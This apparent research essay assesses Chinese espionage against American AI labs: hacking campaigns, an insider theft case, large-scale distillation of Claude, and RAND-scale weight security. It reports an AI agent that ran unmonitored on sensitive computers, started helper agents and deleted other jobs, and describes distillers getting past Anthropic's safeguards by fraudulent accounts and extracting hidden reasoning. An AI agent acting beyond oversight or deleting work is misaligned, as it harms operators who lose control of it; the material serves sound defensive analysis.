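In the early incident figures that Austin collected, the number of machines used to control junk-traffic attacks on websites fell by 46%, but attacks on industrial facilities increased significantly. Most of his figures measure common crime and nuisance attacks, such as defacing web pages, which the NSA does not usually do. Even a large improvement in these figures would therefore be weak evidence of how well China keeps the NSA out.

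In 2019 researchers at Tencent complained that Chinese firms put profit before security, protected data with outdated methods and were poor at tracking state hackers. Universities responded to the lack of trained people, and enrolment in master's degrees in cyber security grew by 44% in a year, to just over 30,000. But a widely quoted Chinese white paper from 2022 forecast a shortage of more than three million specialists by 2027. Companies that sell training benefit from such forecasts, so the true shortage may be smaller.

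The leaks are better evidence than the statistics. The Shanghai police left their dashboard open for more than a year while the current graded protection standards were in force, even though the police enforce those standards. The police system that a researcher found unprotected in Zhangjiakou in early 2026 was also subject to the later rules. The time centre presumably also had a high grade during the intrusion. The rules clearly failed to secure some sensitive offices, but this doesn't show that they are useless, because nobody knows how many break-ins they prevented. The reporting deadlines and higher fines are too recent to judge.

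### Replacing foreign hardware and software

China's most expensive defence is to stop depending on American products. Austin notes that in 2017 the government abandoned a plan for its own operating system and kept using a special edition of Windows that Microsoft had developed with a state-owned partner. The effort has since become more serious. A 2022 directive known as Document 79 reportedly orders state-owned companies to replace foreign software by 2027, and newer purchasing rules steer government offices towards Chinese processors and operating systems. In January 2026 Reuters reported that the authorities had told companies to stop using security software from about a dozen American and Israeli firms.

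Replacing foreign technology with Chinese products closes some of the routes American hackers have used. The NSA used to intercept Cisco routers on their way to customers and alter them, which it cannot easily do to a router that travels from a Chinese factory to a Chinese office. The flaws the agency has collected in Windows, Cisco and Apple products also become less useful as more offices switch. Its hackers would have to study Chinese systems instead, and what they learned would not be useful against many other countries.

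But the new code has had less testing. Researchers around the world have spent decades attacking Windows, and every month Microsoft fixes flaws they find, though sometimes badly. Far fewer people examine a Chinese operating system that hardly anyone uses abroad. During the switch, many offices will also have to maintain old and new products side by side.

Chinese products are also vulnerable to the NSA. The agency had Huawei's source code by 2010, and Austin argues that leading Western agencies can exploit the company's technology at least as easily as Chinese agencies can. At the university, the hackers allegedly used valid logins to get into both the American and the Chinese firewalls, and switching products does not protect against stolen passwords.

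Replacing foreign technology probably makes it harder for the United States to get into thousands of Chinese networks at once, especially at short notice in a war. It does much less to protect a single institution that the NSA badly wants to enter, and it may leave ordinary companies more exposed to criminals for some years. It would also have to cover the devices employees bring to work. According to CNCERT, the hackers reached the time centre through foreign phones, so replacing every server there would not have kept them out.

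## Chinese attempts to obtain American AI models and research

American AI companies hold files that may be worth even more than the Huawei source code that the NSA copied. Chinese organisations have tried to obtain American AI technology through hacking, insiders, and distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. They have obtained by far the most through distillation. Nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading American model's weights.

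The Chinese state's involvement varies from case to case. Security firms link the hackers to the state, and a jury found that one insider meant to benefit the Chinese government. American agencies make the weaker charge that Beijing probably knows about the distillation.

### Hackers who collect AI research

The best-documented hacking case involves research institutions rather than AI companies. *Public and Private Medical Community Targeted by China-Nexus Threat Actor* (Whitsell, McGuiness and Umair, 2026) describes how a group that Google calls UNC6508 spied on medical, academic and military researchers in North America from September 2023 to November 2025.

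The hackers got in through REDCap, a program that medical researchers use for surveys and databases. Google could not confirm the exact method, but it saw the group looking for outdated versions of REDCap, which administrators can leave running beside the current one. Three months after breaking into one university, the hackers installed malware that recorded users' passwords and copied itself into every update. More than a year after the break-in, they used those passwords to log in to an administrator's account and created an email rule named "Patroit", a misspelling of "Patriot", that secretly forwarded messages matching its criteria to a Gmail address.

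The rule covered nearly 150 keywords and other search terms, according to Vicens in *Chinese-linked hackers targeted U.S., Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says*. Besides AI, the subjects included American military command in the Indo-Pacific, drones, offensive cyber programmes and chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease that broke out in China's Guangdong province in July 2025. The case is good evidence of interest in AI research but poor evidence of success, because Google has not named the institutions or said what AI research the hackers obtained.

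The Chinese state's involvement is alleged. Google has high confidence that UNC6508 was responsible, but it infers the group's connection to China from its methods and the subjects it searched for. The inference is plausible, since few other governments would care about both the Indo-Pacific command and an outbreak in Guangdong. The hackers probably would not have reached the email system if the administrator's account had required a second login step or had a password not used elsewhere.

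Google's statements about attacks on AI seem to have changed during 2026. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that in 2025 Google had seen no direct attacks on the most advanced models by the state groups it tracks. In September, Google warned that spies and extortion gangs were increasingly targeting AI research and models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*.

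The two statements are compatible because the first concerns the leading models, while the second also covers hospitals, armed forces and other organisations that use AI. In September, Google again used UNC6508 as its Chinese example, but it had already dated the group's known intrusions to 2023–2025, so the example is weak evidence of an increase in 2026.

At least one group linked to China has targeted an AI company's staff. ITPro's *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials* reports that in 2024 the security firm Proofpoint found that a group it calls UNK_SweetSpecter had sent fraudulent emails to people working on generative AI, including OpenAI employees. OpenAI said its filters had stopped the emails before they reached company inboxes.

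Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) describes campaigns by another group, which it calls TA419, to obtain information about American AI policy. In February 2026 the group posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked a think-tank analyst for comments on the military use of Claude. In July it impersonated Lynne Parker, a former White House science official, and the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker.

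The first emails contained no malicious link. Anyone who replied received a link to a fake file-sharing page, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (2026). The page passed the victim's password and one-time code to Microsoft in real time, so both worked, and it was designed to capture the resulting logged-in session. Passkeys would defeat this method because they only work on the genuine website.

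*Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026), a Reuters story, names Alex Engler, a former White House official, as one target. It says Proofpoint based its attribution on the group's malware, servers and choice of targets, so the state's role is alleged here too. Proofpoint thinks the campaign was meant to help Chinese intelligence follow American AI policy and regulation. An analyst's emails might reveal plans for export controls but would not contain an AI model.

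CrowdStrike (2026) reported in June that hackers linked to China were behind more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against technology companies. AsiaOne's *Chinese hackers pose biggest espionage threat to tech firms, CrowdStrike says* explains that the figures cover the year to March 2026 and include makers of hardware, semiconductors and software of all kinds. The figures do not show how many of the hackers were looking for AI, although CrowdStrike's headline says that China steals AI capabilities it cannot build.

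CrowdStrike also says that one Chinese group's attempts to guess passwords "impacted" more than 340 American organisations, though the group may not have got into all of them. It attributes 47% of state-sponsored "interactive" intrusions to North Korea. That figure and China's 58% add up to more than 100%, so they must measure different things. CrowdStrike named no victims. A Chinese embassy spokesperson rejected what they called "vilification and smears under the pretext of cybersecurity".

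### The Google engineer who copied data-centre secrets

According to the US Justice Department, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, used his existing access, rather than hacking, to copy more than 2,000 pages of confidential information between May 2022 and April 2023. He pasted text from Google's files into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

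The files described the machines Google uses to train and run AI models. They covered the company's own AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The charges did not involve model weights, so a competitor could not have used these documents to run a Google model, but the documents might have saved it years of engineering.

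While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming the chief technology officer of one Chinese company, then founded another. Google noticed a further upload in December 2023, while he was in China, and he assured an investigator that he had kept no confidential material. Google searched his network history only after learning later that month that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company. It then found the earlier uploads, about 19 months after the first one. Security footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at an American office while Ding was abroad.

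In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco found him guilty on all 14 counts, seven of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. To convict him of theft, the jury had to find that he took trade secrets for someone else's economic benefit. To convict him of economic espionage, it also had to find that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. Prosecutors presented evidence that he wanted to help two organisations controlled by the Chinese government and had applied to a state talent programme in Shanghai.

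Ding's intention to help the Chinese state is therefore well established, but the verdict does not show that Chinese intelligence recruited or directed him. He may have seen state support as a way to make his company succeed. The case still reflects badly on Google's internal monitoring, which missed a year of uploads by one employee even though the company has some of the best security engineers in the world.

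### Distillation

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions, saves the answers and trains a weaker model to imitate them. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The answers are most useful when they include the stronger model's reasoning, because the weaker model can then learn the intermediate steps too.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a typical account may not have looked unusual.

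Anthropic published much higher numbers in September, in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026):

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

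These add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the February total. Distillation probably grew, but Anthropic may also have become better at linking accounts to companies. The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor basis for ranking the companies. DeepSeek's total, for example, was about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. Some of the exchanges had other purposes, since Alibaba also used Claude to help build its own research systems.

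Anthropic does not offer Claude in China. The companies got around this through resellers, known as transfer stations. These resellers open accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, or use stolen access keys. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly switched to another set.

Chinese developers also found ways past Anthropic's protection of Claude's reasoning. Claude returns a code that refers to its reasoning instead of the full text. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these codes, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the original reasoning. Another developer tested more than 12,000 requests with different techniques, then used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

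Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude without telling them. One Moonshot customer, who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the PLA, thought they were using the company's Kimi model. They asked it to analyse surveillance data on one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some outside PLA facilities, and Moonshot sent the data to Anthropic. DeepSeek exposed live login details for a Russian government database in the same way.

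Two Chinese companies therefore gave an American company sensitive information belonging to China's armed forces and a friendly government. This was a serious security failure by the companies, but it is weak evidence of how well the PLA protects its own networks. It also makes it less likely that the state closely directed the distillation, because officials in charge of it are unlikely to have approved this arrangement.

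### What the American government alleges, and China's reply

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, which named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (which calls itself Z.AI abroad). The agencies wrote that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which does not necessarily mean that the government ordered the campaigns or helped with them.

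In a joint report published on 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress in AI depends on capabilities taken from American models. One annex covers state support for Chinese developers, and another covers Zhipu and the PLA's Cyberspace Force. State money and military connections would give the government influence over these companies, but would not show that it had ordered them to distil American models.

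The evidence of large-scale distillation is strong because Anthropic could observe the requests. It is much harder to say how far Chinese progress depends on distillation. The agencies call it the "critical core" of these companies' work, but some of their details are questionable. They say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then their dates are wrong. They also list GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download, among the models Moonshot used.

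Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant improvements with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected, which supports the view that distillation helped them a lot. But Anthropic competes with these companies, and its chief executive wants the government to act against them. The companies also needed engineers, a great deal of computing power and capable models of their own to train. Nobody outside the companies knows how good Moonshot's latest model, Kimi K3, would have been without Claude.

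China rejects the claim that its developers have used distillation unfairly. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Beijing threatened reprisals in July 2026 if the United States penalised the developers. China's position has some merit, because distillation is common practice and Chinese companies are not alone in doing it without permission. Google has seen private companies and researchers all over the world try to copy its Gemini models. Many American developers also trained their models on books and websites without asking the owners.

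But this does not excuse false identities or stolen payment cards. The American objection to how the Chinese companies got access is stronger than the objection to distillation itself. For a comparison of hackers and defences, the campaigns mainly show that AI companies have trouble checking who their customers are, because the Chinese companies did not have to break into the networks where the weights are stored.

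AI companies can make distillation harder. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists some of the agencies' suggestions, such as looking for accounts that are active around the clock and quietly switching suspicious accounts to a weaker model. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Few human customers would use Claude that heavily. Resellers could spread the requests across more accounts to avoid notice, but this would cost them more.

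### What stolen weights would add

Distillation lets a company imitate some of a model's abilities, whereas obtaining the weights would give it an exact copy of the model. Ding's documents were useful for building AI systems but did not include a working model.

| | Distillation | Stolen weights | Stolen research or engineering plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | A model with some similar abilities | The original model | Knowledge of how to build or train models |
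| Further training needed | A lot | None to start using it | All of it |
| Models within reach | Those that the taker can query | Any model, including unreleased ones | Future models too |
| After the developer notices | It can block further requests | It cannot recall the copy | It cannot recall the documents |

Someone with stolen weights could train away the model's safeguards and look for weaknesses in a system that American agencies might use. They could also distil the model at any scale without fraudulent accounts.

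Distillation also has advantages over theft. A company can distil each new American model and end up with a model designed for its own hardware, which it can sell or give away. Selling a stolen model openly would be risky because the original developer might recognise it. The thief would also need enough advanced chips to run it, and American export controls are meant to make these harder to get. A shortage of chips would limit a company with millions of users much more than an intelligence agency with a few hundred.

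Distillation therefore probably makes theft less attractive to Chinese AI companies. Google wrote in February that hackers can now copy many AI technologies offered as services without breaking in. Chinese hackers can also use open-weight models without taking anything from an American laboratory. Suspected UNC6508 operators ran one on victims' cloud systems, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*.

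Better Chinese models also shorten the time that a stolen American model is useful. Suppose a Chinese company can match a new American model six months after its release. If hackers need four months to steal the weights, they gain two months' use of the better model. If the gap is two years, they gain 20 months. Kimi K3 rivalled leading American models in July 2026, so the gap on many ordinary tasks seems small.

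The MSS and the PLA may still have a strong motive to obtain American models, because their needs differ from those of a company that sells a chatbot. They might value a model that excelled at hacking even if it was useless for everything else, and American developers restrict access to hacking abilities. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, probably because the public cannot use them rather than because nobody wanted to copy them.

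Zhipu's campaign shows how restrictions can change an attacker's choices. Its researchers first tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's most capable public model. After Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results, they switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which they considered less well protected. If every leading developer protected or withheld its best models, attackers would have fewer easy substitutes, and breaking in to steal weights would become more attractive.

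The motive to steal weights would also grow if American models moved further ahead, or if developers kept their strongest models for internal research. Better protection against distillation is still worthwhile, but it could push some attackers towards the networks where the weights are stored. Developers that restrict a model because of what it can do should therefore protect its weights more heavily than the weights of a model that anyone can use.

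### No confirmed theft of a leading model's weights

The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says that no confirmed public case of model weight theft was known as of December 2025. A year later, there was still no confirmed public case involving a leading American developer. Meta's LLaMA weights did spread online in 2023, but Meta had already shared them with outside researchers.

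In September 2026 Google reported that extortion gangs had stolen proprietary models from several kinds of organisation, including technology and healthcare companies. SecurityBrief US also lists government bodies among the victims of such thefts. The stolen models may have included their weights, in which case there are now confirmed thefts of smaller models' weights. Google did not attribute the extortion cases to the Chinese state.

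There is no confirmed case of anyone stealing weights from the leading developers, though a theft could have gone undetected. There are good reasons to think that none has happened. The files are so large that copying them could attract attention, and most Chinese developers have had easier ways to get what they wanted. A thief would also have to store the weights somewhere in China, where American intelligence might find them.

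But Microsoft may have taken two years to notice the loss of its signing key, and UNC6508 was inside one university's systems for more than a year before anyone noticed. Running a copied model would also not expose the thieves in the way that using the key exposed Storm-0558. American intelligence might keep quiet about a stolen model it found in China to protect its access, and a developer might keep quiet to avoid frightening investors and customers.

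The lack of public cases is only reassuring if a theft would probably have become public. Suppose someone puts the chance that a theft has happened at 20% before checking for public cases. Finding none would lower that estimate to about 11% if half of all thefts became public, but only to about 18% if a tenth did. Nobody knows the true share, and the record of Chinese espionage elsewhere suggests that it could be low.

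It still seems more likely that nobody has stolen the complete weights of a leading model, mainly because theft is difficult and distillation has worked so well. Research secrets are easier to steal unnoticed. Ding's 2,000 pages would fit on a small memory stick, and a description of a new training method might fill only a few pages.

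## How well AI laboratories are protected, and what the national comparison changes

The risk that Chinese hackers steal a leading model's weights depends largely on how well its developer guards them. The usual scale for judging this protection comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies.

### RAND's levels of attackers and defences

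RAND sorts attackers into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defines a matching security level for each, SL1 to SL5. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, lists the resources that go with each level:

| Level | Attackers | Budget for one operation | Duration | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | Several days | Not given |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 | Several weeks | Not given |
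| 3 | Criminal syndicates, corporate spies and insiders | Up to $1 million | Several months | About 10 |
| 4 | Leading state hackers on standard operations | Up to $10 million | About a year | About 100 |
| 5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | Up to $1 billion | Several years | About 1,000 |

A company is at SL4 if it can probably stop most OC4 operations. RAND claims less for SL5, the highest level. It says an SL3 system can "likely thwart" criminals and insiders, but an SL5 system only "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations.

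China could attack at either of the top two levels, OC4 or OC5, depending on how badly it wanted the model. RAND thinks the most capable countries can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year. Even at the maximum budget, a hundred OC4 operations would cost no more than one OC5 operation. A Chinese agency could therefore afford several serious attempts on AI companies each year without making any of them a national priority.

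The RAND study covers 38 ways of getting closer to the weights, from fraudulent emails to a military takeover. In announcing it, RAND (2024) gave the example of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that a model runs on, where an amateur has less than a 20% chance of success and the most capable state has more than an 80% chance. These figures assume an average technology company with only SL1 protection, and an attack counts as a success if it merely brings the attacker closer to the weights. A theft that needed three such steps in a row, each with an 80% chance, would succeed about half the time, and less often against a better-protected company.

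### Where Anthropic and OpenAI stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below SL3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* says the report cited two people familiar with the matter, and that Reuters could not verify it. But Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, told the *Financial Times* on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*.

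Gupta writes that the companies' current protections can deter cybercriminals. That should be true at SL3, but a company just below it may have gaps that a criminal syndicate or a dishonest employee could use. We also don't know how large the gaps are. RAND warns that strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another, so a company with excellent network security could fall short of a level because it vets its staff poorly. RAND also offers its lists of measures as guidance rather than a formal standard, and two competent assessors might place the same company at different levels.

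For Anthropic, the main conclusion rests on the company's own risk report, published in August 2026, rather than on anonymous sources. According to a security blogger's summary, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic wrote that its protections were meant to stop criminal groups, activists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state hackers with new chains of zero-days. It added that no leading developer could yet stop those attackers. The admission is strong evidence about Anthropic but weaker evidence about OpenAI, because Anthropic knows its own security much better than its competitors'.

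Anthropic had earlier narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. In May 2025, according to the change log of its safety policy, it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard must protect against (Anthropic, 2026). Until then, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Eight days after the change, it applied the standard to a model for the first time. The change made the standard easier to meet, but it was better than leaving in place a promise the company could not fulfil.

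The August report lists ten protections for the weights, including limits on how fast data can leave, approval by two people before anyone gets access, and a rule that only approved programs may run. Staff with powerful cloud accounts must log in again every hour, which would limit the use of a stolen login token like the one Storm-0558 took from a Microsoft engineer. rud.is notes that Anthropic published the list but blacked out its caveats about six of the ten protections, and did not say which six. Hiding weaknesses from attackers is reasonable, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how well the protections work.

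RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly on the value of another measure, confidential computing. The processor keeps the weights encrypted in memory even while the model is running, so an intruder who controlled the rest of the machine would find it much harder to read the weights. Confidential computing is not among the ten protections Anthropic lists, although the company may still use it.

Two incidents in the August report suggest that Anthropic's monitoring has gaps. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic got an access key to Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had withheld from the public. They had access for about two weeks. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out, and they did not reach any model weights.

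In the other case, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Anthropic's monitoring did not cover the agent or the helper agents it started. The company learned about them only because one helper deleted a large number of other jobs, apparently by mistake. An intruder more careful than the agent might have stayed on those computers unnoticed.

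AI companies also depend on the security of whoever owns the computers they use. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that model weights are at most as safe as the companies that host them. This is right, and it applies to any developer that rents servers. Microsoft's loss of its signing key shows that even a large cloud company can lose a secret without noticing. The paper's other claim, that Anthropic had probably broken its own policy, is less certain, because it depends on whether a promise to resist corporate spies includes spies employed by the host. Anthropic acknowledges in its August report that its new computers come from several providers, some with better security than others.

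### What SL4 and SL5 would require

Anthropic thinks the industry should be better protected than it is. According to thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's 2026 policy names SL4 in its security recommendation for all developers. But Anthropic says in the policy that it "cannot commit" to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

At SL4, a company isolates the computers that store the weights and uses hardware to limit how fast they can send data out. It builds four independent layers of security because it must assume a state can get through some of them using flaws nobody else knows about. It also periodically tests employees' integrity and vets its investors. SL5 requires eight layers. Except when the model is serving customers, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection, and the company buys hardware and software only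 from extremely reliable suppliers or makes its own. RAND considered SL5 impossible in 2024 and thought reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

Limiting output slows theft because weights are large. Dean assumes thieves would have to copy about two terabytes in a month, or six megabits per second. That is roughly the rate of one high-definition video stream, so it would be hard to spot in a big data centre's traffic. If the hardware allowed only 10 gigabytes a day to leave, copying the weights would take 200 days, giving the company much longer to notice.

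RAND's experts disagreed about this measure. Some thought it very useful and cheap in practice, while others thought it ineffective and a serious obstacle to legitimate work. Both sides have a point. A hacker who controls 20 servers needs only ten days to copy out a model if the limit applies to each server separately. A limit on the whole site is much harder to evade, but it also delays researchers who need to move a model elsewhere.

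The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, while others called this unnecessary or unworkable. Dean assumes that around 1,000 people at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic could interact with weights in their daily research. He also assumes that about 0.5% of the people with access to a leading American company's secrets pass them to the other side, a rate he compares with the share of spies in the Manhattan Project. At that rate, the chance of at least one spy is over 99% among 1,000 people and about 10% among 20. A spy would still have to get past the other controls, but the difference is large enough to justify some inconvenience.

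The slowdown in research from tighter security is hard to estimate. Rosen said that isolating systems, tightening control of suppliers and limiting employees' access could slow model development. RAND also expects SL4 to reduce productivity much more than the lower levels would, but does not estimate the delay in months. The delay would depend partly on the tools researchers get in place of the access they lose. Many researchers could work through an interface that lets them run and test a model but not copy it.

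Protecting a finished model is probably easier than protecting research on the next one. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* presents a design for SL5 sites that only run trained models. These sites use devices that let data travel in only one direction, and they have limited connectivity and fixed software. A company could serve customers under those conditions, but its researchers change their software all the time, so the newest and most valuable weights might be the last to get this protection. Those weights may also include models the public never sees. Anthropic told Axios (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026) that it trains and tests many experimental versions it does not intend to release.

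Some work towards higher security levels has begun. By April 2026, Anthropic had launched research projects that aim for what GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes as "unprecedented levels of security". The projects are an early step, and the company calls its security goals public targets rather than hard commitments. An IFP essay by researchers who worked on the RAND study proposes a national effort to reach SL5.

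Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the companies could do a lot more and that the government should require it. A company that slows its research to improve security may lose customers to one that does not, so a requirement for all of them would remove part of the reason to delay security work. Rosen wants the government to give the companies classified threat assessments and specialist help.

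### Chinese laboratories

In January 2025, as DeepSeek was becoming famous, the security firm Wiz found one of DeepSeek's databases open to the internet without a password, the same kind of mistake the Shanghai police had made. The database contained more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys, and a visitor could have taken control of it. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz reported the problem. The error is good evidence of careless security at a fast-growing company, but Wiz did not report finding any model weights.

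Chinese developers have also published less about how they protect their models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine developers whose policies specify which dangerous capabilities would trigger stronger safeguards, and none is Chinese. Zhipu did sign international commitments in Seoul in 2024 that included protecting unreleased weights against hackers and insiders. A company may be well protected without publishing a policy, and may not deliver everything a published policy promises, but outsiders have even less evidence for judging a Chinese laboratory.

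The bigger difference is that leading Chinese companies release the weights of many of their models. RAND points out that guarding particular copies has no value once the weights are public. DeepSeek would gain nothing by applying SL4 security to a file that anyone can download, so weak protection of a published model is a business decision and not much evidence of the company's skill.

These companies still need to protect their unreleased models, training methods and customers' data, and to stop anyone from secretly altering a model before its release. Moonshot and DeepSeek handled some customer data badly when they forwarded sensitive requests to Anthropic. American laboratories are probably better protected overall, partly because they have more to lose. But nobody has published an assessment of a Chinese laboratory on RAND's scale, and the known incidents are too few for a confident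 comparison.

### How the AI 2027 forecast has held up

Dean wrote his forecast as a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, competes with a Chinese one, DeepCent. Dean made RAND's levels stricter by adding numbers. In his version, a company reaches a level only if it has a 95% chance of stopping an attacker of the corresponding level from stealing the weights in under two months.

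He thought OpenAI and Anthropic were at about level 2 at the end of 2024, mainly because they could not reliably stop insiders, and that Google might be at level 3. He expected the leading American companies to stay at level 2 through 2025 and reach level 3 in 2026, as their models became more useful for AI research. This looks roughly right, or perhaps slightly optimistic, for the two companies in the *Financial Times* report.

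Dean's forecast for China looks less accurate. He expected Chinese companies to invest little in security before 2026, which is plausible. He then expected the government to begin merging them into one national project around the middle of 2026 and bring it to level 3 as well, mainly out of fear of American sabotage. But that summer Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek were still running separate distillation campaigns against Anthropic. A secret project could exist alongside them, but there is no public sign of the merger Dean's forecast depended on. China's leading AI companies therefore seem unlikely to have caught up with America's in security.

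In the scenario, China steals OpenBrain's best model in early 2027. The American government finds out within a month and helps the company improve its defences. Both countries reach level 5 towards the end of the year, China a few months before the United States. These predictions have not yet been shown to be right or wrong.

Dean also polled security professionals anonymously at workshops on AI security. He reports a strong consensus that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030. Most respondents thought that companies would need government help to reach SL5, and there was some agreement that this would take more than six months even with a great deal of help.

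The polls are weak evidence of what will happen, because workshop audiences are small and people who attend a workshop on AI security are more likely than others to think that AI security is bad. Still, anyone who thinks a theft is more likely than not between April 2025 and the end of 2029 must put the average yearly chance at about 14% or more.

Dean expects research secrets to be much harder to protect than weights. He assumes thieves need only one kilobyte a month, less than a page of text, to take a useful share of a company's latest ideas. He says stealing weights takes about a million times as much data, but by his own figures it takes two billion times as much. A limit on outgoing data cannot stop a leak as small as one kilobyte. A company also cannot lock these ideas in one place, because RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that some of them can get out through a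 short conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

### A worked estimate of theft

This example uses invented numbers to show which facts matter. Suppose state hackers make five serious attempts a year to steal a leading American company's model weights, and each has a 10% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance of at least one theft is about 41%. If better protection cuts each attempt's chance of success to 2%, the yearly chance of a theft falls to about 10%.

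These results depend on Chinese offence and the company's protection, not on the quality of China's own defences. A leak from a police office in Shanghai doesn't make an American company any harder to steal from. Even if China defends its own systems badly, that should give an AI laboratory little reassurance.

The estimate also shows how strict the requirements have to be. Dean's standard for each level is stopping 95% of attempts, but a company that stopped exactly 95% of OC4 attempts and faced five a year would still have a 23% chance of losing its weights each year.

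Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, because they all meet the same defences. For example, there might be a 50% chance that the company has a hidden weakness. Each attempt would have a 20% chance of success if the weakness exists and no chance otherwise. The average is still 10% per attempt, but the yearly chance of at least one theft drops from 41% to 34%, because some of the successes would fall in the same year.

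The estimate could rise or fall as each side learns. If the hackers learned from each failure, and their chance of success rose from 10% on the first attempt to 12%, 14%, 16% and 18% on the next four, the yearly chance of a successful attack would be 53%. If the company learned more than the hackers did, and their chance fell to 8%, 6%, 4% and 2% instead, the yearly chance would be 27%. The company can only learn from attempts it notices, so good detection is useful even against attacks that would have failed without it.

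None of these changes matters as much as whether each attempt has a 10% or a 2% chance of success. The true figure is unknown, and RAND's security levels do not provide it. A company at SL3 cannot claim to stop most state operations, but a state may still fail because the files are large or its hackers make mistakes.

Whether the extra protection is worthwhile depends partly on how much it slows research. Suppose the American company is six months ahead of its Chinese competitors and a theft would wipe out the whole lead. Reducing the yearly chance of theft from 41% to 10% would then save about 1.9 months of lead on average. If the protection slowed research by 10%, it would set the company back 1.2 months a year and still be worthwhile. A 20% slowdown would set it back 2.4 months, which would be too much if the lead were all that mattered.

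A thief could also misuse the model, so theft matters beyond its effect on the lead. According to Gupta, American officials had disclosed that Anthropic and OpenAI had developed software that could break some encryption standards. Daily Sabah adds that officials did not consider the danger immediate and widespread. A model with this ability would still be worth stealing for that alone, and its developer should accept a larger delay to protect it.

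### Whether fear of retaliation would reduce the attempts

One objection to the estimate is that China's defences may affect the number of attempts. If American hackers can easily get into Chinese networks, Beijing might fear retaliation and hold back. Suppose this reduces the number of attempts from five a year to two. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one theft that year falls from 41% to 19%.

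This argument has two problems. First, a more cautious government might cancel the careless attempts and keep the best ones. Two attempts with a 20% chance each give a 36% chance that at least one succeeds, which is hardly better for the laboratory than before. Second, there is little sign that fear of retaliation has restrained Chinese espionage. China has known since at least 2014 that the NSA had hacked Huawei, yet Salt Typhoon and Storm-0558 went ahead. Austin's argument that China is deterred by its own weak defences concerns a war over Taiwan, where the stakes are far higher and the attacker is obvious. The theft of a file is much easier to deny, and the United States could retaliate only if it noticed.

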